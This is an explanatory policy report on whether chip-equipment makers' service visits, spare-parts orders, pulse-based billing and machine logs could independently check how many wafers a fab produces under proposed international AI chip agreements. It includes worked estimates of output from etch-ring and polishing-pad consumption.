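# Equipment makers' service and spare-parts records as independent evidence of chip factory activity

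## What does a fab declare, and why ask its equipment makers?

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, thin discs usually 300 millimeters across. Fabs buy nearly all their machines from a small group of equipment makers, such as ASML in the Netherlands, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. For years after the sale, these companies send engineers, replace worn parts and install upgrades, and they record each job in their own files.

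Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit or track the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these agreements would require knowing how many such chips fabs are making. A fab or its government can declare the number, but one with something to hide would declare a false one. Equipment makers' service and spare-parts records might expose a false declaration, because heavily used machines should need more parts and repairs than idle ones. No known inspection scheme uses the records this way.

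### From wafer to AI chip

A chip consists of many patterned layers. To make a layer, a deposition machine first lays a thin film over the wafer, and another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating on top. A lithography machine, or scanner, then projects the layer's pattern onto the coating. A developing liquid washes away part of the coating, and an etch machine removes the film where the coating is gone. Other machines clean the wafer, polish it flat or add atoms that change how the silicon conducts electricity. Inspection machines look for defects along the way.

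Then the wafer goes back for the next layer. Fabs don't buy a separate set of machines for every layer, so each wafer goes through the same kinds of machine repeatedly. Each trip of a wafer through a machine or chamber is called a pass. An advanced wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps over about three months. A packaging plant then cuts the finished wafer into individual chips, called dies, and for AI chips joins each die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The main die of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, measures about 814 square millimeters, so a wafer has room for a little over sixty.

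| Machine | What it does to the wafer | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Projects a layer's pattern | ASML; Nikon and Canon for older types |
| Deposition | Lays down thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Etch | Removes film where the pattern is open | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects, measures features | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech |

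Scanners matter most for what a fab can make. EUV scanners, which only ASML sells, use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. DUV immersion scanners shine deep ultraviolet light through a film of water and print coarser patterns, though a fab can make finer ones by exposing and etching the same layer several times, which takes more passes per wafer. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), export controls have kept EUV machines out of China, but SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, and its main customer Huawei are acquiring DUV immersion scanners and repurposing them. A check that tracked only EUV machines would therefore miss AI chips made with DUV scanners.

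### What a declaration would contain

No treaty or standard specifies what a fab declaration must contain. A useful one would list the fab's machines by type, serial number and location. It would also give the number of blank wafers that enter production each month, called wafer starts, which is the industry's usual measure of output. Finally, it would list the kinds of chips made, such as AI chips or phone processors, and the process generation, the family of manufacturing steps that companies sell under labels such as "5 nanometer". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a registry along these lines, in which fabs would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales.

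The machine list sets an upper limit on wafer starts. ASML gives the speed of its NXE:3800E EUV scanner as 230 wafers an hour in its annual report for 2025. One scanner running nonstop for thirty days would make 165,600 passes. If a process needs twenty EUV passes per wafer (an assumed round number), one scanner can support at most 8,280 wafer starts a month, and ten can support at most 82,800.

Suppose that a fab with ten of these scanners declares 20,000 wafer starts. The figure may well be true, since demand may be weak, some of the scanners may be new, or another type of machine may be holding up the line. But the fab could also be making three times what it declares. An inspector cannot tell which by counting scanners, because the count gives capacity and the dispute is about utilization, the share of capacity in use. Wear and repair are of interest only because they might be evidence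 of utilization.

Equipment makers are much less help in checking which chips a fab makes, because a scanner exposes a phone processor and an AI chip in much the same way. The difference is visible in the finished chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that large memory and specialized matrix-multiplication circuits make current AI chips easy to recognize. Checking the product therefore falls to whoever monitors chip testing and packaging.

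### Why an agreement would need to check it

An agreement on AI chips depends on somebody counting the existing chips, adding new ones, subtracting scrapped ones and checking that the rest are where their owners say they are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounting system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tracks declared nuclear material through declared facilities. Fab output is the main addition to such a registry. If a fab understates its output, the surplus chips are never registered, and an inspector who later counts chips in the registered data centers will find no registered chips missing.

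Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concede in a footnote to *Verification for International AI Governance* that secret production would make an accounting based on known chips misleading. They are somewhat reassured that resources are finite, since money and engineers that a country puts into known production are not available for secret production. This reasoning holds for a hidden fab but is weak for a known fab that under-reports, where the same buildings, machines and staff make both declared and undeclared wafers.

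Under-reporting output at a declared fab seems a more likely way to cheat than building a secret one. The British government's Council for Science and Technology (CST) estimates that a fab costs about $20 billion. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex to build in secret. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers new production easier to track than chips already sold, since a few sites make nearly all high-end AI chips. Both arguments are persuasive about finding fabs, but they don't establish how much a known fab produces.

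If a check on wafer starts had to work alone, it would need to detect errors of roughly five percent. Suppose the fab that declares 20,000 wafer starts a month hides another 1,000. At 63 dies per wafer, with sixty percent of them working, the hidden wafers yield about 38,000 H100-sized chips a month. In under three months, that is enough for a hidden data center of 100,000 chips, the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out when the owner is actively concealing it. The cheater would still need memory and packaging for all those dies, and only three companies make the memory, so the cheating could also be caught outside the fab.

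### What the proposals say about fabs

No agreement in force in December 2026 appears to require a fab or a government to declare chip production. The nearest thing to a multi-state pact on semiconductors is the Pax Silica Declaration, from a summit the US State Department convened in December 2025. The countries that announced it include the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which are home to every equipment maker in the table above. Ten more countries signed in June 2026. But Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, classifies the declaration under international trade and lists its instrument as export licensing, rather than reporting of wafer starts.

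Everything else is only a proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) has the fullest catalogue. Key companies in the supply chain would register their production sites with a central verifier and keep chain-of-custody documents recording each transfer and storage of components. Inspectors would visit the fabs, which number fewer than twenty for the most advanced AI chips, and check among other things that they "have the manufacturing capacity claimed". They would use cameras, interviews with employees and inventory audits. Because this check concerns capacity, it has the problem of the ten scanners, although continuous monitoring could in principle count wafers directly.

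The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues goes further. A technical body would coordinate monitoring of AI chip production from fabrication onward, and production would stop at any site where monitoring was not feasible. The treaty's executive council, at first just the United States and China, could cap annual production, and would have to agree unanimously before anyone transferred AI chip manufacturing equipment between member states. The draft leaves the methods for monitoring a fab to an annex that nobody has written yet. If a treaty ever used equipment makers' records, an annex like that would probably be where it provided for them.

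*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists fab inspections, which could verify, for example, that a fab makes no more than a set number of chips or only authorized designs. For a fab that is supposed to be shut, it suggests satellite imagery and electricity monitoring. Other work addresses different problems. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) ask whether a finished chip has been tampered with. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification, all of which concern AI chips in use or the people who work with them.

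Two proposals involve the machines or the companies that build them. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an international body to coordinate declarations, inspections and reporting by firms that manufacture chip tools. They aim to track essential equipment and components so that nobody can equip an unapproved fab. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, suggests locking a fab's machines to a single approved chip design, with a representative of an international body authorizing any change. The fab would make special security processors, and the lock would control what it prints but would not show how heavily the fab is used.

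None of these proposals appears to name service or spare-parts records as evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories. Six of the eight include some tracking of chip production and three include fab inspections, but no category covers what an equipment maker knows about a machine after delivering it. The categories are coarse (one of the eight sources lists up to a hundred measures), so the sorting could have missed a passing mention. Koopmanschap and Barten do recommend tracking chip-making equipment alongside chips to strengthen fab controls later on. Service records would be one way to do that, but they don't suggest using them.

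### Three tests for an independent witness

Evidence from equipment makers can be useful even when inspectors are allowed inside the fab. Harack and colleagues argue that verification starts from what a party declares and then needs parallel efforts to catch what the declaration leaves out. People can also fake inspections, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns while recommending visits to data centers. Its example is the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. And a state may refuse to let foreigners into its fabs at all, which would leave only evidence from outside.

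Outside evidence is most valuable when it comes from an independent witness. A witness is independent if it made its records for some purpose other than the check (purpose), the declaring party cannot edit those records (custody), and the witness gains nothing from giving a false answer (interest).

A fab's own production software meets the test of purpose, because the company uses it to run its business, but it fails the other two tests because the fab controls the records and has a stake in what they show. An electricity supplier meters a fab for billing, but where the state owns the grid and also signs the declaration, the declarer controls the meter records. Satellite pictures are outside the declarer's control, but they often belong to the rival government that suspects the cheating.

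The purpose of an equipment maker's service records counts in their favor as evidence. The maker keeps them to bill customers, honor warranties and stock the right parts, and did so long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. ASML, for example, said in its 2025 annual report that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its High NA machines, the newest kind of EUV scanner. It included the figure to show progress with a new product. The figure is a total for all customers, so it can't be used to check any one of them, but it shows that a maker sometimes learns how many wafers have gone through its machines.

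Custody of the records is less clear. The maker keeps its files on its own systems, usually in another country, where the fab cannot change old entries. But the fab can influence what gets recorded, because it decides who enters the building and which data leave it, and it can do some repairs with its own staff. China also has its own equipment makers, including Naura and AMEC, and if the Chinese government were the declaring party, their records would be within its reach. Those records would then provide little independent evidence about a fab full of domestic machines.

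The weakness of this evidence is that equipment makers have a stake in what it shows. ASML sold 70 percent of its DUV immersion systems to Chinese entities in 2024, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025). A company with sales like these has a lot to lose by reporting that a Chinese customer is making more than it declares. It also faces pressure in the other direction because it needs export licenses from its home government. If its records contradicted a fab's declaration, the fab would be quick to say that the maker had told that government what it wanted to hear. Either suspicion would damage the evidence even if it were wrong.

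Asking several makers may partly solve this problem. An advanced fab normally runs machines from several of the companies in the table, which have headquarters in three countries and keep separate files. A maker that shaded its answer to protect a customer would have to coordinate with the others so that their reports on the same fab over the same months agreed. Baker and colleagues use similar reasoning when they combine largely independent layers of verification, each of them imperfect. Asking several makers helps less if they all depend on the same customer, since they then share a motive to keep quiet.

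## What do equipment makers record about the machines they have sold?

Equipment makers generally know where their machines went, what broke and which parts they sent. They know much less about how many wafers each machine processes. That count is normally stored on the machine and on the fab's own computers, and the maker sees it only if the fab shares it. One important exception is an ASML maintenance contract for laser light sources, under which the customer pays by the pulse.

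### One scanner from delivery to scrap

No maker publishes the layout of its service database, and practice differs between companies, but makers keep similar records on most machines. One example is a DUV immersion scanner that ASML sells to a fab outside Europe.

The maker opens a file on each machine before delivery, recording its serial number, configuration, customer and address. Immersion scanners need an export license to leave the European Union, according to ASML's annual report for 2025. The license application names the buyer and the destination, so a government holds some of the same facts. ASML's engineers then install the machine and run an acceptance test to show that it prints accurately and quickly enough to meet the contract. Both sides normally sign the result. An inspector can use the measured speed, because it limits how many passes the machine could make when new.

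Once the scanner is in production, the maker's engineers come to do scheduled maintenance and fix faults. After each job the engineer writes a report with the serial number, the date, the symptom, the work done, the parts used and often the hours of downtime. The report goes into the maker's database, and the fab usually gets a copy. Large fabs often have the maker's engineers on site full time, so entries can be almost daily. If the fab gives a job to its own technicians, the maker may get no report.

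A parts order records the part number, quantity, date and delivery address. It doesn't always identify the machine, because fabs keep spares, and a part bought in March may go into any of twenty scanners in August. Some makers keep their own stock at the fab and bill for a part when somebody takes it off the shelf, which gives a much better indication of when the part was used.

Many expensive parts go back for repair. In 2025 ASML reused 90 percent of the parts that came back from customers' fabs and from its own factory. A returned part is better evidence than an order because a technician outside the fab can examine it, and wear on a valve is harder to fake than an entry on a form. Some parts also carry their own counters, and vacuum pumps often log their running hours.

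Where the examination happens matters. ASML has repair centers in South Korea, Taiwan, China, the United States and the Netherlands, according to TrendForce's *ASML Moves Ahead with New Beijing Repair Hub in 2025* (2025), and it planned another in Beijing to reduce shipping time and spare-parts costs. If China were the declaring party, a part repaired in Beijing would stay within its jurisdiction. ASML would presumably still copy the repair record to its systems abroad, but nobody outside China would have handled the part.

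Capacity calculations should include upgrades because they change what a machine can do. In the same annual report, ASML gives two speeds for the NXE:3800E, 220 wafers an hour and the 230 used earlier, and describes upgrading machines already in fabs to the newer specification. Over thirty days of nonstop running, the extra ten wafers an hour add up to 7,200 passes. At the twenty EUV passes per wafer assumed earlier, the fab could start another 360 wafers a month for each scanner. An inspector with an out-of-date upgrade list would underestimate the fab's maximum capacity.

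In the interview that accompanied its results for the second quarter of 2026, ASML (2026) said that much of its upgrade business is now software, which takes little machine time and raises productivity at once. Such an upgrade may involve no hardware delivery, but the maker's files still record the software version and license. Customers pay for these upgrades, so the maker has reason to keep these records accurate.

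About 95 percent of the systems ASML sold in the last thirty years are still in use, and many customers sell the ones they no longer need. When ASML refurbishes a used scanner, it can link the old serial number to the new address. When a broker resells one, ASML may not learn where it went until someone asks for parts or software. ASML can more easily track a scanner that moves within one company, because the machine needs careful realignment afterwards and the owner will usually want ASML's help.

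Makers' records are weakest on retirement. A fab can switch a machine off for good without the maker's engineer present, so the maker relies on the customer to report it or infers it when orders stop. The records are more useful for catching a false claim of retirement. If a fab declares that it scrapped a scanner in 2025, and the maker's engineer repairs the scanner with that serial number in 2026, the fab would have to explain the discrepancy.

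| Record | Who writes it | Where it sits | What the fab can do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number and site | Maker | Maker's sales files; often a government's license files | Nothing, until it moves the machine |
| Acceptance test | Maker and fab together | Both | Neither side can change it alone |
| Service visit | Maker's engineer | Maker's database, copy at the fab | Use its own technicians instead |
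| Parts order | Fab or maker's engineer | Maker's order system | Stockpile, or order for another site |
| Returned part | Repair center | Maker's database | Keep or scrap the part |
| Software and upgrades | Maker | Maker's files and the machine | Decline the upgrade |
| Relocation | Maker, if it helps with the move | Maker's database | Move the machine without telling the maker |
| Retirement | Usually the fab | Maker's database | Report it falsely, or not at all |

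The fab's influence over what gets recorded grows as the machine ages and its own staff learn to look after it.

### How a machine accounts for its time

Wafer counts are in the machine data, and appear in the records above only where an engineer happens to note one down. A modern machine counts the wafers it has processed and the hours it has run. Depending on its type, it may also count laser pulses, robot movements or the hours during which an etch chamber's plasma was on. It logs every alarm, every recipe it runs (the list of settings for one processing step), and sensor readings such as temperature, pressure and gas flow.

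Raw logs differ from maker to maker. To make them comparable, most of the industry follows standards from SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply and build fabs. The standard for measuring machine time is SEMI E10, which sorts every hour into one of six states:

| E10 state | What the machine is doing |
|---|---|
| Productive | Processing wafers for production, including rework |
| Standby | Able to run, but waiting for wafers, an operator or another machine |
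| Engineering | Running experiments or tests of the process or the machine |
| Scheduled downtime | Undergoing planned maintenance or setup |
| Unscheduled downtime | Broken down or under repair |
| Nonscheduled | Outside planned working time, for example during a plant shutdown |

Suppose that in one 168-hour week an EUV scanner is productive for 120 hours, on standby for 20, in engineering use for 8, in planned maintenance for 12 and broken down for 8. The first three states count as uptime, so the scanner is up for 148 hours, or 88 percent of the week, and productive for 71 percent. At 230 wafers an hour, it can complete at most 27,600 wafer passes in its 120 productive hours.

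Uptime includes the hours when a machine is ready but idle, so it doesn't measure output. If the same scanner had stood idle for those 120 hours for lack of orders, the hours would count as standby instead of productive time, and its uptime would still be 88 percent. Makers care most about uptime because it reflects the quality of their machines and service. An inspector would need the productive hours or, better still, the wafer count.

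ASML does get both kinds of number for its High NA machines. *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播* (業績會第一現場, 2026), a summary of the results call for the first quarter of 2026, reports that these machines had processed over 500,000 wafers with 80 percent availability. Either customers share these figures or ASML's engineers collect them on site. But High NA is a special case, because few of these machines exist and customers need ASML's help to get them working. A fab with a ten-year-old immersion scanner has much less reason to share its figures.

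The E10 states also have a loophole that matters for a production declaration. A machine's software can detect that a wafer is going through, but the fab's staff or scheduling software decides whether the batch counts as production or engineering. A fab that wanted to hide wafers could label some of them as experiments, which would lower its recorded productive hours without changing the machine's wafer count. The wafer count is therefore safer evidence than the E10 report that the fab derives from it.

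Technicians reset some counters whenever they replace a part, because these counters show when the next replacement is due. A low reading on one of them means only that the part is new. A lifetime total is more informative, and an inspector could subtract two readings taken three months apart to find how much the machine was used in between. Machines usually overwrite detailed logs after a while because the logs take up a lot of space, so they would be of little help in a dispute over the previous year.

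### From the machine to the fab's computers

A machine normally sends its data to the host, a computer that belongs to the fab, over a link called SECS/GEM. The link is named after two SEMI standards. SECS-II (E5) defines the format of the messages, and GEM (E30) defines how the machine must behave. A third standard, HSMS (E37), carries the messages over an ordinary computer network.

When a fab sets up an etch machine, for example, the fab's host computer sends it a list of events to report and the values to include with each one. As a wafer leaves the chamber, the machine sends the host a "wafer finished" message with the wafer's identity, the chamber, the recipe and the time. The host passes these values to the manufacturing execution system, the software that tracks every batch through the fab and decides where the wafer goes next. If the network fails, many machines can store their messages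 and send them later.

Fabs that use 300-millimeter wafers follow additional standards. One of them, E90, tracks each wafer's position inside the machine, which produces a nearly complete history of every wafer. That history would settle most questions about output if outsiders could trust it, but the fab keeps it in its own production software, and the equipment maker has no copy.

A newer group of standards, called Equipment Data Acquisition (EDA) or Interface A, is used alongside SECS/GEM. EDA carries far more sensor data and lets several programs subscribe to the same machine at once, whereas a GEM link normally has a single host. The fab controls the subscriptions, and nothing technical would stop it from granting one to the maker or an inspector. So far, though, the standards exist to help the fab's own engineers.

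### What fabs let out

Data can leave the fab in several ways. An engineer on site can read the counters and copy logs, if the fab's rules allow it. The fab can export a log file and send it to the maker, often after removing recipe details. It can open a temporary remote session so that a specialist abroad can look at a fault while the fab's staff watch. Or it can keep a permanent connection that sends the machine's data to the maker continuously.

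Nobody seems to have published a survey of how many fabs use each arrangement. This is a serious gap, because the four arrangements produce very different evidence. A standing connection gives a continuous record, in which even an interruption is informative. When a fab releases log files case by case, the maker gets only a few days of data around each fault. Those days are also unrepresentative, because the machine was in trouble at the time.

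The evidence of what makers record in practice is indirect. Lam Research's chief executive named "Equipment Intelligence-enabled services", which depend on machine data, among the drivers of growth in customer support in the June quarter of 2026, according to the call transcript in Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The transcript doesn't indicate how many fabs use these services or whether the data leave the building. The software for such a service can run on a server inside the fab, in which case the maker may see only what its engineers see on the screen. ASML has said that it can detect when an EUV scanner is disconnected, which suggests that it is in regular contact with at least some of those machines.

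Fabs are strict about connections that let data out because their recipes are among their most valuable secrets and such connections can also let malware in. In August 2018, TSMC staff connected a newly installed machine to the network without detecting that it was infected, and the virus spread through the company's factories in Taiwan, stopping production on many machines. SEMI later published a cybersecurity standard for fab equipment, E187, and in March 2026 Taiwan's government and SEMI set up a scheme to certify machines against it. Under the scheme, described in the Administration for Digital Industries and SEMI's *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026), accredited laboratories test the equipment and certificates last three years.

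The certificate applies to the machine and doesn't oblige the fab that buys it to allow any remote sessions. Certification could make some fabs more willing to allow connections, but that is a guess. The fabs that make the most advanced chips have the most valuable recipes and probably the strictest rules on connections, but they also have the newest machines, which need the most help from their makers. It isn't obvious which matters more, so an inspector would have to check each fab.

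### What the service contract measures

Companies record numbers more carefully when money depends on them, so the terms of a service contract affect how carefully the maker keeps its records. In the simplest arrangement, the fab pays per visit, and the maker bills for the engineer's hours and any parts. Each job then produces both a service report and an invoice, which should match.

Under a subscription, the fab pays a regular fee and the maker covers an agreed list of work and parts. Subscriptions brought in more than two-thirds of Applied Materials' service revenue in fiscal 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Applied Materials Q4 FY 2025 Results Emphasize AI-Focused Mix*. A flat-fee invoice is nearly worthless as evidence of activity, because the fee is the same whether the machine is busy or idle. The maker's internal records may be better than under pay-per-visit, though, because the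 maker now pays for the parts and has a strong reason to track how fast each customer uses them.

Some contracts guarantee uptime, and the maker pays a penalty or gives a discount if the machine is down too often. Both sides then have to agree on the hours of downtime, usually using definitions based on E10. Each side gains if a stoppage is blamed on the other, so a figure they agree on every month is probably accurate, though it measures only uptime.

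ASML has a service contract that charges by use, which would be the most useful kind for checking a declaration. The notes to its annual accounts have for years described this service, OnPulse, which covers the lasers that supply light to DUV scanners. ASML owns Cymer, a large maker of these lasers. Under OnPulse, ASML counts the pulses each laser has fired and bills the customer monthly at a price per pulse. The laser fires mainly to expose wafers, so the bill is close to a monthly record of how much printing a scanner did. The bill also has a serial number and a date, and the customer has agreed to pay it.

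For a country that makes AI chips without EUV machines, this pulse count would be the most promising record in the file. But it doesn't translate directly into a number of wafers, because a layer that needs a higher dose of light takes more pulses, and lasers also fire during tests and calibration. Not every laser is under such a contract, and some scanners have lasers from Gigaphoton, a Japanese competitor, whose records an inspector would have to request separately.

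It is less clear whether ASML also charges by the wafer for EUV scanners. Its 2024 annual report attributes the rise in service sales to a larger installed base and to "higher system utilization levels at certain customers". A fee per wafer would make service sales rise with machine use, but so would an ordinary contract if busier machines need more billable work. In the interview on its second-quarter results for 2026, ASML linked the growth in service to the rising number of EUV machines and did not mention a charge per wafer. The 2024 report does show that ASML's service income depends partly on how hard customers run their machines, and that ASML knows which customers are running them harder.

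The results releases from Applied Materials (2026) and Lam Research (2026) don't mention a charge per wafer either. That is weak evidence that no such charge exists, because results releases don't usually describe contract terms. Using billing records in an agreement would require checking the contracts themselves.

### The four companies compared

All four companies earn large sums from machines they have already sold, but each defines "service" differently, so their totals need adjusting before they can be compared.

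ASML reports revenue from service and upgrades as a single figure, installed base revenue. Komo's *Semiconductor Equipment* puts it at €8.2 billion for 2025, which fits the growth rates in ASML's own annual report. The figure rose by 26.2 percent that year, but part of the increase was unrelated to how much the machines were used. ASML explains that upgrading many NXE:3800E scanners at customers' sites shifted a substantial part of EUV system revenue into installed base revenue. Installed base revenue has continued to rise, reaching €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the earnings call transcript *ASML Holding NV* (2026).

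Applied Materials has changed what it counts as service revenue. 电子创新网's *AI不只是GPU的生意，应材财报透露的产业变局！* (2026) calculates from the company's results that service revenue was $6.90 billion in fiscal 2026, up 20.2 percent. That implies about $5.74 billion for fiscal 2025, but the company originally reported $6.39 billion for that year. The difference of roughly $640 million, about a tenth of the original figure, comes from equipment for older, 200-millimeter wafers, which the company used to count as service and has since moved to its equipment division.

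Lam Research's "customer support-related revenue and other" totaled $8.35 billion over the four quarters to June 2026, based on its releases. This includes new machines from the Reliant line, which Lam sells for less advanced processes, so it does not measure service and parts alone. Tokyo Electron's "field solutions" category includes a similar mixture of parts, service, modifications and used equipment.

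| | ASML | Applied Materials | Lam Research | Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed base | About 95% of machines sold in 30 years still in use | Tens of thousands of machines | Roughly 100,000 chambers | More than 90,000 machines |
| Service revenue, latest full year | €8.2 billion (2025) | $6.90 billion (fiscal 2026) | $8.35 billion (fiscal 2026) | Not established |
| What the figure includes | Service and upgrades | Service, parts and upgrades | Service, spares, upgrades and new Reliant machines | Parts, service, modifications and used machines |
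| Products that use machine data | Remote diagnostics | AIx | Equipment Intelligence | TELeMetrics |
| Known contract types | Full service, labor only, parts only, pay per job, pay per pulse | Mostly subscriptions | Terms not public | Terms not public |

Equipment makers don't all count their installed bases in the same unit. Lam counts chambers, and a single etch machine can have several, so its figure can't be compared directly with Tokyo Electron's count of whole machines. A fab's declaration and a maker's records could disagree for this reason alone, so an inspector would have to establish which unit each one uses before accusing anyone of hiding equipment.

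## How much output can be inferred from maintenance and part replacement?

Equipment makers' service and parts records are good evidence that a machine is at a fab and has been running. They also allow an estimate of how many wafers it has processed, but the error is nearly 20 percent even if the inspector knows the fab's process fairly well. They contain almost nothing about which products it has made.

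### What each claim needs

The capacity check that Scher and Thiergart propose depends mainly on the first claim, while the fab inspections and shutdowns in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* would depend on the other three.

| Claim | What an agreement could check with it | Records that bear on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is at the site | Declared capacity | Serial numbers, acceptance tests, service visits | Machines can move without the maker's help |
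| It has been running | A shutdown | Wear parts used, faults repaired, laser pulses billed | Tests and upkeep also use parts |
| It processed about so many wafers | A limit on production | Wear parts used, wafer and pulse counters | Parts and passes have to be converted into wafers |
| It made a particular product | A list of authorized designs | Almost none | The fab holds the recipes and masks |

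One dated repair visit to a machine with a known serial number is nearly enough to show that the machine is at the factory, because it has to be there for the engineer to work on it.

Spare-parts records also make it fairly easy to show that a fab is running. A closed fab should need almost no wear parts, so an inspector checking a shutdown doesn't have to know how many wafers each part lasts. A handful of orders would prove little, since technicians may run some machines occasionally to keep them in working order, but hundreds of etch rings a year would be hard to explain if the fab were closed.

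Fabs also have a good reason not to replace parts on idle machines. An etch machine removes material with plasma, an electrically charged gas, and a ring around the wafer keeps the etching even out to the wafer's edge. The plasma wears the ring away. Fitting a new ring is quick, but restoring the vacuum and requalifying the chamber can take one to two days, according to *Focus Ring Replacement Method for a Plasma Reactor* (Koltonski, 2015), a patent application from the memory maker Micron. A fab is unlikely to lose that much time unless the old ring is worn.

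More maintenance and parts data wouldn't identify which product a factory was making. In 2026 ASML reported that Intel had processed more than one million wafers on High NA machines. That total combined machine testing, research and production, and the production covered only selected layers of some PC processors. Nobody could work out from it how many processors Intel made.

A scanner logs which mask it is using. A mask is the plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and it normally belongs to one chip design. But the fab names its own masks, so the log identifies a product only if the fab explains the names truthfully. Some memory chips need long, deep etches that use up etch parts quickly, so the mix of worn parts may distinguish broad types of fab, but it wouldn't distinguish two chips made with the same process.

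### Parts that fabs replace by use

Some maintenance is scheduled by the calendar, such as a yearly inspection, and can't be used to infer output. Maintenance triggered by a count of wafers, operating hours or something similar is more informative. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* attributes growth in service sales to a larger installed base and more upgrades as well as to heavier use. Total service sales are therefore too coarse for estimating output, which requires data on individual parts with known lifetimes.

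**Etch rings.** Etch machines make their plasma with radio-frequency (RF) power, and an RF hour is an hour with that power on. According to Koltonski, fabs typically have to replace the ring every 700 to 1,000 RF hours, and the machine's software can be set to swap it after a certain number. Fabs usually schedule cleaning by RF hours too, because the hours reflect the amount of etching, though some go by the number of wafers, according to *Chamber Cleaning* by the equipment maker Plasma-Therm.

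To turn RF hours into passes, an inspector has to know how long the plasma is on for each wafer, which depends on the recipe. A ring that lasts 850 RF hours serves 6,000 passes at 8.5 minutes each, or 25,500 at two minutes each. RF hours can also include time when no wafer is being processed. Plasma-Therm gives the example of cleaning a chamber with an oxygen plasma for 20 to 30 minutes after every 10 hours of processing, which would add 3 to 5 percent to the RF hours if the counter includes it.

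**Polishing pads.** Fabs polish wafers flat on rotating pads and count each pad's life in wafers. Pads would therefore be the simplest part to infer output from if their lives didn't vary so much. In *Technological breakthrough in pad life improvement and its impact on CMP CoC*, Huey, Mear and colleagues found an average life of 250 wafers in their case study, with a range of 100 to 400. A newer pad from the materials company 3M, used for a light final polish in a 14-nanometer process, lasts up to 2,000 passes.

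A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and polishes each one 12 times would need about 11,500 pads a year if each pad lasted 250 passes, but only 1,440 if each lasted 2,000. The improved pads that Huey and colleagues tested lasted twice as long as conventional ones, so a fab that switched to them would have ordered half as many pads to make the same number of chips.

One kind of deposition machine knocks atoms off a metal block, called a target, and they settle on the wafer as a thin film. *Method and system for target lifetime* (Chang, Chao and Wu, 2007), a patent granted to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, measures a target's life in kilowatt-hours. Under ideal conditions, the number of wafers coated by a given target in a given machine rises in proportion to the energy used. Thinner films give more wafers per kilowatt-hour, so halving the thickness would roughly double the number of wafers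 each target coats.

These lifetimes depend on what the fab is making and how it runs the machine, and equipment makers keep trying to lengthen them. The patent *Focus Ring Regeneration* describes restoring a worn ring inside the chamber after a certain number of wafers or when the ring gets too thin. Another patent, *Mid-Ring Erosion Compensation in Substrate Processing Systems*, describes a controller that corrects for wear based on the hours a ring has been in use. If a fab adopted either method, its rings would probably last longer, and an inspector who kept using the old lifetime would underestimate the fab's output.

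### From parts to wafer starts

No published inspection method appears to convert spare parts into wafer starts, but the arithmetic is simple. The number of parts a fab used up is the number delivered minus any that went into its stock. Multiplying by the passes each part lasts gives the total number of passes, and dividing by the passes each wafer needs gives the number of wafers:

W = (D − S) × L / p

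Here W is the number of wafer starts over some period, D is the number of parts delivered, S is the growth in the fab's stock of that part (negative if the stock shrinks), L is the number of passes per part, and p is the number of passes each wafer makes through the kind of chamber that uses the part. Wafers take about three months to finish, so the estimate works better over a year than over a month.

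In a hypothetical case, a fab declares 20,000 wafer starts a month, and each wafer makes 30 passes through etch chambers that use the same type of ring. That is 7.2 million passes a year. At 6,000 passes per ring, the fab should use 1,200 rings a year, but the equipment maker's records show that it delivered 1,500. If none of them went into stock, they were enough for 1,500 × 6,000 / 30, or 300,000 wafers a year, which is 25,000 a month. The fab seems to be processing 25 percent more wafers than it declared.

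This gap is much weaker evidence than it looks. Differences in how long individual rings last add little error to the yearly total. If ring life varies by 20 percent around the average, early and late failures largely cancel out over a year, and the error in the total is 20 percent divided by the square root of 1,500, or about 0.5 percent.

The serious errors are in the averages, because they affect every ring in the same direction and don't cancel out over more rings. Suppose the inspector's figure for L is uncertain by 15 percent and the figure for p by 10 percent. If these errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of 15² + 10², or about 18 percent. The inspector would then expect an honest fab to use 1,200 rings, give or take 216, so 1,500 is only 1.4 standard deviations too many. If the errors are normally distributed, an honest fab would show a gap at least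 this large about one time in twelve, so one or two out of twenty honest fabs would look like cheaters every year.

The 15 percent may be optimistic. Koltonski's range of 700 to 1,000 RF hours is already plus or minus 18 percent around its midpoint, and any uncertainty about how long the plasma is on for each wafer would add to that. To reach 15 percent, the inspector would need to know something about this fab's maintenance schedule and recipes.

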